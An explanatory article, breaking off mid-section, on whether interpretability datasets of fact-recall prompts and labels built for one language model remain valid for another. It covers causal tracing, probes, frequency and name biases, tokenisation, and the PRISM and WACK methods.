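# Whether interpretability datasets built for one language model transfer to another

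## What is an interpretability dataset, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

An interpretability dataset is a collection of texts that researchers run through a language model to study how it arrives at its output. Researchers often choose sentences meant to bring out one behaviour, such as recalling a fact, and take measurements while the model processes them. If the model completes the sentences by some route other than recall, the measurements describe that other route, and researchers can't tell this from the measurements alone.

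*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives a simple case, the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with the correct completion "Sweden". One model may have stored the children's author's birthplace during training. Another may have stored nothing about her and guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Both models output the same word, so marking it right or wrong does not distinguish the two cases. Suppose a researcher establishes that the first model stored the fact, and labels the sentence "fact recall". Can a colleague who studies the second model use that label?

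### From a prompt to a completion

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. To produce a longer text, the software uses these probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

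Between input and output lies a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then revises the vectors. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token position an activation, or a hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the revision as a sum. For the token at position i, after layer ℓ,

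x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a and m are the outputs of the layer's two sublayers. The attention sublayer, which produces a, brings in information from other positions, though only from earlier ones. The MLP sublayer, which produces m, is a small network of its own (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

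In the Lindgren prompt, the model predicts the next word from the vector at "in", a token that by itself carries no information about the author. Any information the model uses about her, whether a stored birthplace or only the sound of her surname, must reach "in" from the positions of "Astrid" and "Lindgren" through attention, the only sublayer that moves information between positions. Several of the methods below exploit this layout.

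Researchers who study facts usually write them as fact tuples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, and the model has to supply the object. The format is narrow, but it specifies exactly where the subject appears in the sentence and which token should come next, and the methods need both.

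### Five methods and the examples they call for

Causal tracing corrupts a model's input and then restores its hidden states one at a time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which runs the model three times on each prompt. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens to obscure who or what the sentence is about. In the last run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one layer and one position, and let the computation continue from there. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of the correct object with the state restored, minus its probability in the corrupted run.

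Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) had completed correctly. The average probability the model gave the right object was 27.0 per cent. Adding noise to the subject cut it to 8.47 per cent. Restoring the single most effective state at the subject's last token raised it to 19.5 per cent, an indirect effect of about 11 points.

The method measures how a probability falls and recovers, so it needs prompts that the model under study completes with the expected object. To find such prompts, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete facts from their own collection, CounterFact, and kept the cases where it named the right object before any other capitalised word. This filter does not test how the model reached its answer, so "Sweden" would pass by either route.

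The noise level has to suit the model too. Meng and colleagues set it at three times the standard deviation of GPT-2 XL's token vectors and chose other levels for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies causal tracing to a different type of language model, still estimates the level once per model. So people who use the method already accept that one of its settings does not carry over from one model to another.

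Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching, in which the replacement state often comes from a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one state from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. This kind of experiment needs matched pairs of prompts, and the model has to complete both prompts in a pair as expected.

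Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which blocks connections between positions to find where critical information travels, while causal tracing restores states to find where that information is held. They set the attention weight between two positions to zero over a run of neighbouring layers (nine at a time in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Blocking "in" from receiving anything from "Lindgren" would show whether the name matters at those layers. Both methods need much the same kind of examples, and Geva and colleagues drew a separate random sample of correctly completed queries for each model, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

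The logit lens reads a model's intermediate states without changing its computation. It applies the unembedding, which normally comes after the last layer, to a vector from an earlier layer, producing a ranked list of tokens. When Geva and colleagues did this at layer 40 of GPT-2 for the subject "Iron Man", the top of the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". Such a list is easiest to interpret when the prompt has one predictable next token. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy graduate students, one participant who wanted to see the model form a rhyme had to rewrite the prompt because the model favoured a more common word that did not rhyme.

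The logit lens also fails outright on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. A good set of prompts can therefore look useless on a new model because the lens fails on that model.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. To build one for stored facts, a researcher would run many prompts through the model, save the vector at the last position of each, and label each vector, for example as "stored" or "not stored". The researcher would then train the classifier on part of the collection and test it on the rest. The classifier learns what to look for only from the labels. According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a good score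 shows that the activations correlate with the label, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its output. The score may also reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang, whose control experiments Belinkov describes, scrambled the labels so that a probe could succeed only by memorising them, and found that the more complex probes often did.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels for its training. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of a very large stock. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the steps. An encoder maps the activation z to a much longer vector h(z), one entry per feature, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ẑ from it. Training minimises

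‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. The method requires a great deal of text, which researchers run through the model, with its weights frozen, to collect activations. They then work out what a feature stands for, often by looking up the inputs that activate it most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. Shu and colleagues recount that Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for sycophantic praise, which phrases like "a generous and gracious man" strongly activate.

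### Prompts, completions and labels

We can think of a dataset as a table with three columns: the prompt, the expected completion, and a label that records what the example shows. In one row, the prompt might be "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the completion "Sweden", and the label "fact recall". Some datasets don't have all three columns (text for a sparse autoencoder has only the first). The columns transfer very differently to another model.

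Prompts always copy. They are text, and any language model will accept them.

Completions need to be checked on the second model, but this usually takes little compute. One run per prompt is enough to find the cases where the model continues with a different word. Its vocabulary may also split the expected word into pieces. Geva and colleagues count the first piece as the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) avoid such splits in one task of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by using only names that are a single token in every model they test. When Meng and colleagues used their GPT-2 XL prompts on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they dropped the cases where the larger models would have predicted a different word.

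When a dataset is copied to another model, its labels can become false even if the prompts and completions stay the same. A label such as "Lindgren is a proper noun" describes the text, so it holds for every model. But "the model recalls this fact" describes a particular network, and it is false for a second model that relies on the name instead. Readers can't detect this error from the prompt and answer alone. Saynova and colleagues distinguish four such processes behind a completion, and they make a separate dataset for each model because stored facts and biases differ between models.

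Wrong answers raise the same difficulty. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland. The model correctly answered "Polar bear" when a few neutral examples preceded the question, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be factual and precise. The paper classes the second answer as an error despite knowledge, because the model can produce the right answer. If a model never produced "Polar bear" under any of the test prompts, the same wrong answer would be labelled ignorance. "Knowledge" here means only passing a stated test, such as giving the correct answer in every one of several samples.

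A model-specific dataset has examples or labels that come from testing the model under study. A shared dataset, which some papers call generic, has the same examples and labels for every model. Sharing can be legitimate. In one MIB task, for example, the prompt states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour among four options, so the right answer follows from the text alone. But Mueller and colleagues hold that an analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally do the task. Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B chose correctly every time, Llama-3.1 8B in 92 per cent of cases and GPT-2 Small in 6 per cent. The labels are still correct for GPT-2 Small, but running it on these prompts does not show how it answers multiple-choice questions, because it mostly cannot answer them.

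### Three things that "transfer" can mean

A claim that a dataset transfers from one model to another may be about its examples. They transfer if each prompt still elicits in the second model what its label describes. The Lindgren sentence transfers as an example of fact recall only if the second model also recalls the fact.

The claim may instead be that the dataset can be used to build a working tool for the second model. A researcher runs the old examples through that model, collects its activations, fits a new probe or sparse autoencoder to them, and finds that it works. (Moving a finished tool is a different question, on which Belrose and colleagues report that a lens they trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of the same model.) Valid examples and a working tool often go together, but either can occur without the other. A probe can work despite some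 false labels if the errors follow no pattern. It can also fail when every label is correct, because the model does not encode the property in a form that a simple classifier can detect. A sparse autoencoder uses no labels, so the remaining question is whether the text is suitable for training it.

Label errors that follow a pattern cause more trouble than random ones, and with facts a pattern is likely. Saynova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were less likely to know facts that seldom occur in their training data, so the facts that one model has stored and another has not will tend to be obscure. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 prompts "stored" or "not stored" by testing one model, and 200 of the labels are false for a second model. A probe trained on the second model's activations with these labels might learn to separate famous subjects from obscure ones. It could score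 well against the same labels, but the score would be weak evidence of what the second model has stored. A fair test needs labels that are true of the second model, at least for the test examples.

Finally, the claim may be that findings about the first model also hold for the second. Dataset transfer properly concerns the examples and the tools that researchers fit on them, but claims about findings depend on whether those transfer. Meng and colleagues saw broadly similar traces in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, though early attention played a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a sharper contrast in models based on Qwen, where early attention sublayers contribute more than MLP sublayers to recall at the subject's last token. That may well be a real difference in how the networks store facts, but a difference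 in the examples could produce a similar contrast if one model had stored most of the facts in the sample and the other often inferred them from names. Meng and colleagues dropped the prompts on which two models gave different words, but this does not rule out that possibility, since a model that recalls Lindgren's birthplace and a model that infers it from her name both answer "Sweden".

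## Why can the same prompt test different things in different models?

One model may recall Astrid Lindgren's birthplace while another infers it from her name, because they learned different facts and different ways of answering in training. Researchers can study part of this difference directly in the few models whose training text is public, such as BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo. With enough computing power, they can count how often a fact appears in the text and compare that count with whether the model gets the fact right.

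### How often a fact appears in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this counting on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that a text naming both often states the link between them. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did. Larger models also did better. On questions with over 100,000 such documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the much smaller BLOOM-560M.

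The document counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matching documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves. Human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which is evidence against this, but unlike the models, they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. A retraining experiment is better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. Accuracy fell substantially on the questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model had mostly failed those too.

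Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject. On their 14,000 questions, GPT-3 scored 35 per cent and GPT-Neo 20B 25 per cent. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the scores were 19 and 16 per cent, so most of the gain from a larger model came from well-known subjects. Page views give only one number per subject, so they can't show that one model's training text covered the subject better than another's.

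*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. A formula combining parameter count with the topic's frequency in training data explained 60 per cent of the variance in recall across 16 models from four families, but 74 to 94 per cent within single families. The gap suggests that families differ in some other way that affects recall, although the frequency estimates may also be more accurate for some families than for others.

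Even when researchers can search the whole training corpus, document counts are less reliable for predicting whether a model will recall a particular fact than the correlations suggest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and searched its training corpus, Dolma, for documents that mention both subject and object. The logarithm of the count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of recall. They then predicted that the model would recall an English fact if at least 108 documents mentioned the pair. This rule was right 82 per cent of the time, but OLMo-7B recalled about 80 per cent of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have done nearly as well. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts with counts below that language's cut-off, and Liu and colleagues attribute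 this mainly to learning from English text. Researchers therefore still have to test a second model to find out whether it has a fact.

Frequency also affects the form in which a model holds a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried to imitate what a model does between subject and answer with a formula for each relation:

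o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of the relation, such as every musician paired with an instrument. To test the formula, Merullo and colleagues used it to edit subjects' hidden states and recorded how often the edits changed the model's prediction as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar as the instrument Miles Davis played.

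The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in training. The average rate exceeded 90 per cent above roughly 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Both OLMo models were trained on Dolma, so a relation with 2,000 joint appearances per pair would probably fit the formula in OLMo-7B but might well not in OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to establish that model size determines the threshold.

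Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which form a model has. OLMo-7B, given five worked examples in the prompt, named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the edits worked in only 44 per cent of cases. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. However, examples that a model answered wrongly worked as well for fitting W and b as those it answered correctly, so Merullo and colleagues could use the same eight examples per relation in every model. A shared dataset therefore suits this tool better than it suits causal tracing.

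The name a prompt uses for its subject also matters. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, his pseudonym. It named the wrong sport for the Spanish footballer José García Castro but the right one when he was called Pepillo II. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that, in a pilot with Pythia-12B, changing only the subject's name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7 per cent of pairs. They then tested 13 models on 15,888 such pairs. Changes of spelling or accents did little harm, but initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* often failed.

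In the ten of these models with searchable training text, accuracy rose with how often the person or thing appeared in that text. For alternative names, it usually also rose with how often the particular name appeared. The separate contributions were small (partial correlations of 0.15 and 0.06 for alternative names in Pythia-12B). Still, when a fact is labeled "not stored" after one failed prompt, the model may have stored it but be unable to recall it from that name.

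A prompt can also contain an answer that conflicts with the one a model learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts that say the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. A model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or copy "London" from the prompt. Across 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, Pythia models answered from memory more often when the country was frequent in the training text. Larger models also answered from memory more often overall, and as model size grew, this increase appeared first for frequent countries and then for rarer ones. The same prompt may therefore test memory in a large model and copying in a small one.

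Yu and colleagues also found that copied answers and answers from memory depend partly on different components. In Pythia-1.4B, they multiplied the signal from a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer) by −0.7, which raised copied answers to 88 per cent and reduced answers from memory to 4 per cent.

### Right answers from names and templates

A model can give the right answer without having learned the fact, because it can rely on which words often appear together in its training text. Suppose "Barack Obama" appears with "Chicago" more often than with any other city. A model might then ignore the word "born" and wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago". The same method would give the right answer for anyone whose name appears most often with their birthplace.

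Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how far models do this. Retraining was too expensive, so they used a standard formula from causal inference:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model predicts an object because it is the one that appears most often with the subject in the training text. They measured this relation separately at each level of how often the subject and object appear together, then averaged over the levels. Across 32 models, they found significant effects both for the object that appears most often with the subject and for the object that most often follows a given template. The causal reading depends on a diagram of causes that they drew up, and a common cause missing from it would distort the estimates.

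Researchers call a template's influence on a model's answers prompt bias. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured it in BERT-large, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. They compared LAMA, a widely used set of fact prompts, with a new set that had the same 41 relations but in which every possible answer to a relation occurred equally often. The five most common answers per relation covered only 7.78 per cent of the new set, yet BERT's five most common predictions covered more than 52 per cent. Its precision fell from 30.36 per cent on LAMA to 16.47 per cent on the new set.

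Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that the prompt became "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the predictions without a subject correlated above 0.6 with those for the full prompt. A prompt can also score best without expressing the relation being tested. For where a person worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.01 per cent and "x was born in y" scored 40.25 per cent, because the answers that "born in" tended to produce happened to match those in LAMA. They reached the same main conclusions with RoBERTa-large, a related model.

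Name bias and lexical overlap are clues to the answer in the subject's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, measured their effect by deleting questions with helpful names from LAMA. They first deleted questions with lexical overlap, where the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by". These made up 12 per cent of all questions and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. To reduce name bias, they prompted BERT for the language, city or country suggested by each part of a person's name, and deleted the question if the right answer was among the top three. BERT-base scored 29.2 per cent on the original questions, 22.3 per cent after the first deletion and 20.2 per cent after both.

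The deleted questions might have been easier for some other reason. To check, Poerner and colleagues compared BERT with a version that received a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of the subject's name. That version's score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 per cent, so the names probably account for most of BERT's loss. However, the reduced set is not neutral between models, because it leaves out the personal names from which BERT infers answers, and another model may infer answers from different names.

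GPT-style models, which see only the preceding words, have these biases too. Saynova and colleagues invented people and places, so no model could have learned facts about them. GPT-2 XL gave Japan as the citizenship of Hirashima Hideyoshi and completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". Llama 2 7B began its answer for Ha Songmin's citizenship with "South", as in South Korea. With real subjects, Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about countries was high and did not depend on the subject's popularity, which suggests that the models often answered from surface cues. A set of country questions could therefore appear to contain facts that several models know, even if the models recall few of them.

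### Answers that models split into tokens

Many tests look only at the first token a model predicts. In the dataset that Saynova and colleagues built for Llama 2 7B, the completion of "Don Broco, that was started in" is "Bed", the first piece of "Bedford". The completion for where the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros III Botaneiates died is "Constantin", for Constantinople. Because the Llama 2 models split answers into small pieces more often, Saynova and colleagues had to loosen their marking rule for them. They accepted a prediction that matched the start of the expected answer, as long as it was above a minimum length.

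A first token can belong to several answers. Liu and colleagues point out that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both begin with "Ant", and they check the whole generated answer for this reason. Causal tracing usually follows the probability of one token, so the problem is harder to avoid there. If a model splits "Bedford" in two,

P(Bedford) = P(Bed) × P(ford | Bed)

Suppose one model has "Bedford" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.30. Another splits the name in two, giving "Bed" 0.40 and then "ford" 0.50 after it, so the whole name has a probability of 0.20. Comparing first tokens would rank the second model higher, although it is less likely to produce the right answer. Subject names also split differently, so the "last token of the subject", where causal tracing often finds its largest effects, may be a whole surname in one model and a fragment in another.

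Tokenisation can affect which questions enter a dataset. Cao and colleagues dropped every query whose answer was not a single entry in the vocabulary of the models they tested. In Poerner and colleagues' comparison of models with different vocabularies, BERT had about 21,000 possible answers, while two of its competitors had about 18,000.

### Training that comes later

The facts a model can recall change during training. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B reached about 80 per cent accuracy in English by step 50,000 and had gained little more by step 400,000, while its recall in Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. Labels from an early version of the model would probably stay fairly accurate for English but become outdated for Catalan. Nishida and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 from the end of its first training stage because the second stage uses different text from the corpus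 they had counted.

Poerner and colleagues provide a small but direct comparison of answers before and after further training. ERNIE and KnowBert are versions of BERT-base that received additional training together with vectors representing people, places and things. All three completed "The native language of … is" for five French-speaking actors:

| Actor | BERT | KnowBert | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|
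| Jean Marais | French | French | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian | Italian | French |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian | French | French |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |
| Annick Alane | English | English | English |

A test would count the fact about Marais as known in all three models, even though the answer can be guessed from his first name. ERNIE differs from the other two on Ceccaldi, whose name sounds Italian. Over the full question set, removing the helpful names lowered BERT's score by 9.0 percentage points, KnowBert's by 7.1 and ERNIE's by 5.7, so the later versions seem to depend on names somewhat less. That difference can't be attributed to the additional training alone, because ERNIE and KnowBert also have new layers and a new source of information.

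There is less evidence about instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and answer like an assistant. Nishida and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Qwen 3 30B-A3B-Instruct, and both gave inconsistent answers when the subject's name changed. But they did not test the versions from before instruction tuning, so we can't tell from their results what the tuning changed. Until someone runs the same fact prompts on both versions of a model, it is safer to treat the tuned version as a new model and test the examples again.

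### What similar training text leaves in common

Models from different developers are still trained on much the same material. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five corpora, including C4, Wikipedia and the Pile (the training text of Pythia and GPT-J). Different teams had collected the corpora by different methods, but the rank correlations between the counts ran from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one corpus is usually common in the others. Some biases also recur across models. In examples from Saynova and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gives Canada as the citizenship of Balo Windhair, an invented person, and Llama 2 7B gives the same answer for Wanda Hagel, who is also invented. Saynova and colleagues trace both answers to the prompt template.

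Datasets of famous facts therefore seem likely to transfer better than datasets of obscure ones. This is an inference, since Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora, not the facts that different models know. Their correlations may also overstate how well the corpora agree on rare facts, because the study discarded questions for which it found no relevant document. Two models would be expected to differ on a fact that appears in only one of their training corpora.

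Suppose that two models each answer 800 of 1,000 common questions and 160 of 1,000 rare ones correctly, and that whether one model answers a question correctly is unrelated to whether the other does. (Real models overlap more than this.) If a researcher keeps only the questions that one model answers correctly, the other would answer 640 of the 800 common ones correctly, or 80 per cent, but only about 26 of the 160 rare ones, or 16 per cent. Exactly one model would be right on 320 common questions and only about 268 rare ones, because both models fail most of the rare ones. But a researcher who needs examples of recall can't use questions that both models fail, so the 80 and 16 per cent are the relevant figures.

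## How is a dataset built for one particular model?

A researcher who wants examples of fact recall, or of a certain kind of error, has to test the model under study, because a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. Two published methods do this by prompting the model many times. PRISM, by Saynova and colleagues, sorts completions by the process that probably produced them. WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge"), by Simhi and colleagues, sorts wrong answers by whether the same model can also give the right one.

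### PRISM and the four prediction scenarios

PRISM applies three criteria to a completion. Does it complete a fact? Is the model confident in it? Is it free of heuristics, meaning surface cues such as the sound of a name? The answers define four prediction scenarios:

| Completes a fact | Confident | Free of heuristics | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Generic language modelling |
| Yes | No | – | Guesswork |
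| Yes | Yes | No | Heuristics recall |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exact fact recall |

Saynova and colleagues take the real facts from seven relations in LAMA: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place where an organisation was formed, and "capital of". They leave out relations whose answers often overlap with the subject's name, and those where a few answers dominate. For each relation they use several wordings from ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased templates. Citizenship, for example, has seven wordings, including "[X] is a citizen of" and "[X], who holds a citizenship of".

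Researchers insert a subject into every template for its relation and record the model's three most probable next tokens for each prompt. Each prompt paired with one of these predictions is a candidate row. The researchers discard predictions such as "the" or "a" because these do not complete a fact.

A prediction counts as confident if it is among the top three for at least five templates, and as guesswork if it appears for only one. Predictions that appear for two, three or four templates are left out of both sets. Saynova and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. The confidence test is stricter for relations with fewer templates. A prediction must appear for all five place-of-birth templates, but for only five of the 16 country-of-origin templates.

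Three filters look for heuristics:

- The lexical overlap filter flags a prediction that matches part of the subject's name, such as "Sal" for the capital city "San Salcos".
- The name bias filter gives the model the prompts "[X] is a common name in the following city:" and the same for "country", with the subject's name in place of X. It flags the original prediction if it is among the ten most probable next tokens for either prompt.
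- The prompt bias filter replaces the subject with a generic word, so that "Tokyo is the capital city of" becomes "It is the capital city of". It flags the prediction if it is still among the top ten.

The name and prompt filters run on the model under study, so they detect that model's associations. Finally, Saynova and colleagues use a subject's average Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a cut-off of 1,000, to estimate whether the model has memorised facts about that subject.

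To collect examples of exact fact recall, they take LAMA subjects above the cut-off, discard every prediction that is wrong or that a filter flags, and keep an answer if it still appears for at least five templates. For guesswork examples, they take LAMA subjects below the cut-off and keep predictions that appear for only one template and are a valid type of answer. For example, GPT-2 XL had "Russia" among its top three predictions for "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" but not for any other wording. LAMA's answer is Berlin, though a correct guess would also have qualified.

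For heuristics recall, Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects from an online name generator. For relations about people, they generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles. For the remaining relations, they generated towns, companies, bands, magazines and other subjects. They removed any name that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept predictions that were confident and showed exactly one type of heuristic.

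The generic language modelling set consists of sentences from Wikipedia. Each begins with part of its article's title and has at least five words, with no more than three capitalised. The sentence is cut off after at most ten words, then discarded if the next word in the article starts with a capital letter or is a number, because the model might be completing a fact. One sentence that passed was "Benjamin later joined a number of". These checks use only the text, so the same sentences can be used for any model, and the published examples for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B share some sentences.

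The datasets have the following numbers of rows, with the number of distinct facts in brackets:

| Model | Exact fact recall | Heuristics recall | Guesswork | Generic language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 (191) | 8,352 (1,868) | 3,282 (3,181) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 (580) | 8,414 (1,960) | 2,917 (2,846) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 (601) | 9,224 (2,062) | 2,822 (2,220) | 1,000 |

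PRISM is meant to supply clear examples of each scenario, and it drops many completions that it cannot classify. These numbers therefore do not estimate how often each model recalls facts or relies on heuristics.

### Two prompts, step by step

The prompt "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" comes from a fact in LAMA, which gives Ong's country as Singapore. His page-view score of 1,418 is above the cut-off. GPT-2 XL has "Singapore" among its top three predictions for all seven citizenship templates, so the prediction counts as confident, and it is correct. No filter flags it, because "Singapore" is not part of Ong's name and is not among the model's top ten predictions when the prompt asks where "Thomas Ong" is a common name, or when "He" or "She" replaces the name. The prompt therefore enters the exact fact recall set.

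The prompt "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" uses an invented name with a page-view score of 0. GPT-2 XL ranks "Ukraine" among its top three predictions for six of the seven templates. "Ukraine" counts as a place because it begins with a capital letter. It is not part of the name, and the prompts with "He" and "She" do not produce it, but it is among the model's top ten predictions for countries where "Serok Nuvrome" is a common name. Only the name bias filter flags it, so the prompt enters the heuristics recall set.

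Nothing obvious in "Serok Nuvrome" points to Ukraine, so people listing suspicious names would probably have missed this cue. Another model might associate the name with a different country or with none. To label the two prompts for Llama 2 7B, a researcher would have to repeat every step except getting Ong's page-view score, which would still be 1,418.

### Where PRISM's labels can go wrong

PRISM's memorisation test is therefore not specific to the model, although Llama 2 13B probably knows more obscure facts than GPT-2 XL. Page views also measure the popularity of the subject, not of the fact, so a well-known person's little-known place of death passes as easily as their nationality. The other checks reduce these errors, because the particular model's answer must also be correct, confident and unflagged. For a stronger model, the main problem is probably that the cut-off excludes obscure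 facts the model does recall. With a weaker model, a fact about a famous subject may pass even though the model relied on a cue that the filters missed.

The filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made confident predictions about invented subjects in 1,771 cases that no filter flagged. It linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy and "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec, presumably because of better-known people with those surnames. More than half of the cases, 938, concerned capitals, a relation the name filter does not cover. Saynova and colleagues left all these cases out of the heuristics set. If each case is one row, the filters missed about one in six of the confident predictions about invented subjects, not counting those with more than one type of heuristic.

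An answer about a real subject can rely on the same sort of cue and still end up in the exact recall set. For instance, Ong is a common surname in Singapore. The name filter did not detect GPT-2 XL using this association, but it tests for it with only two prompts. The page-view and correctness checks make such mistakes less likely but don't rule them out.

The row counts also overstate how much evidence the dataset contains. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 rows of exact fact recall come from only 191 facts, an average of about seven rows per fact. Rows about the same fact differ only in wording, so their measurements will tend to resemble one another. In the extreme case where all rows for a fact gave identical results, and each fact had the same number of rows, a confidence interval that treated rows as independent would be too narrow by a factor of

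√(1,322 / 191) ≈ 2.6

Anyone who trains a probe on these rows should also keep all wordings of a fact together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can succeed on test rows because their facts were also in its training data.

PRISM accepts any of the model's top three predictions, so an exact recall row may contain an answer that the model ranks second or third and would not normally output. The heuristics set uses invented subjects, while the exact recall set uses real ones. Causal tracing gives different results for the two sets, but some of the difference could come from how a model processes unfamiliar names rather than from its use of heuristics. A set of real, obscure subjects for which the model relies on a heuristic would help separate these explanations, but researchers would need a better test of whether the model knows the fact.

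### WACK and the test for known questions

WACK starts with questions instead of sentences to complete. Simhi and colleagues drew 30,000 random questions from each of two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and excluded those with answers longer than five tokens. They tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The prompt contains three worked examples, such as a question about the capital of France with the answer "Paris", followed by the question under test. The model answers six times. One answer is greedy, meaning the software always picks the most probable next token. The other five are sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness but still favours probable tokens. Each answer can have up to five tokens and must contain the exact expected answer.

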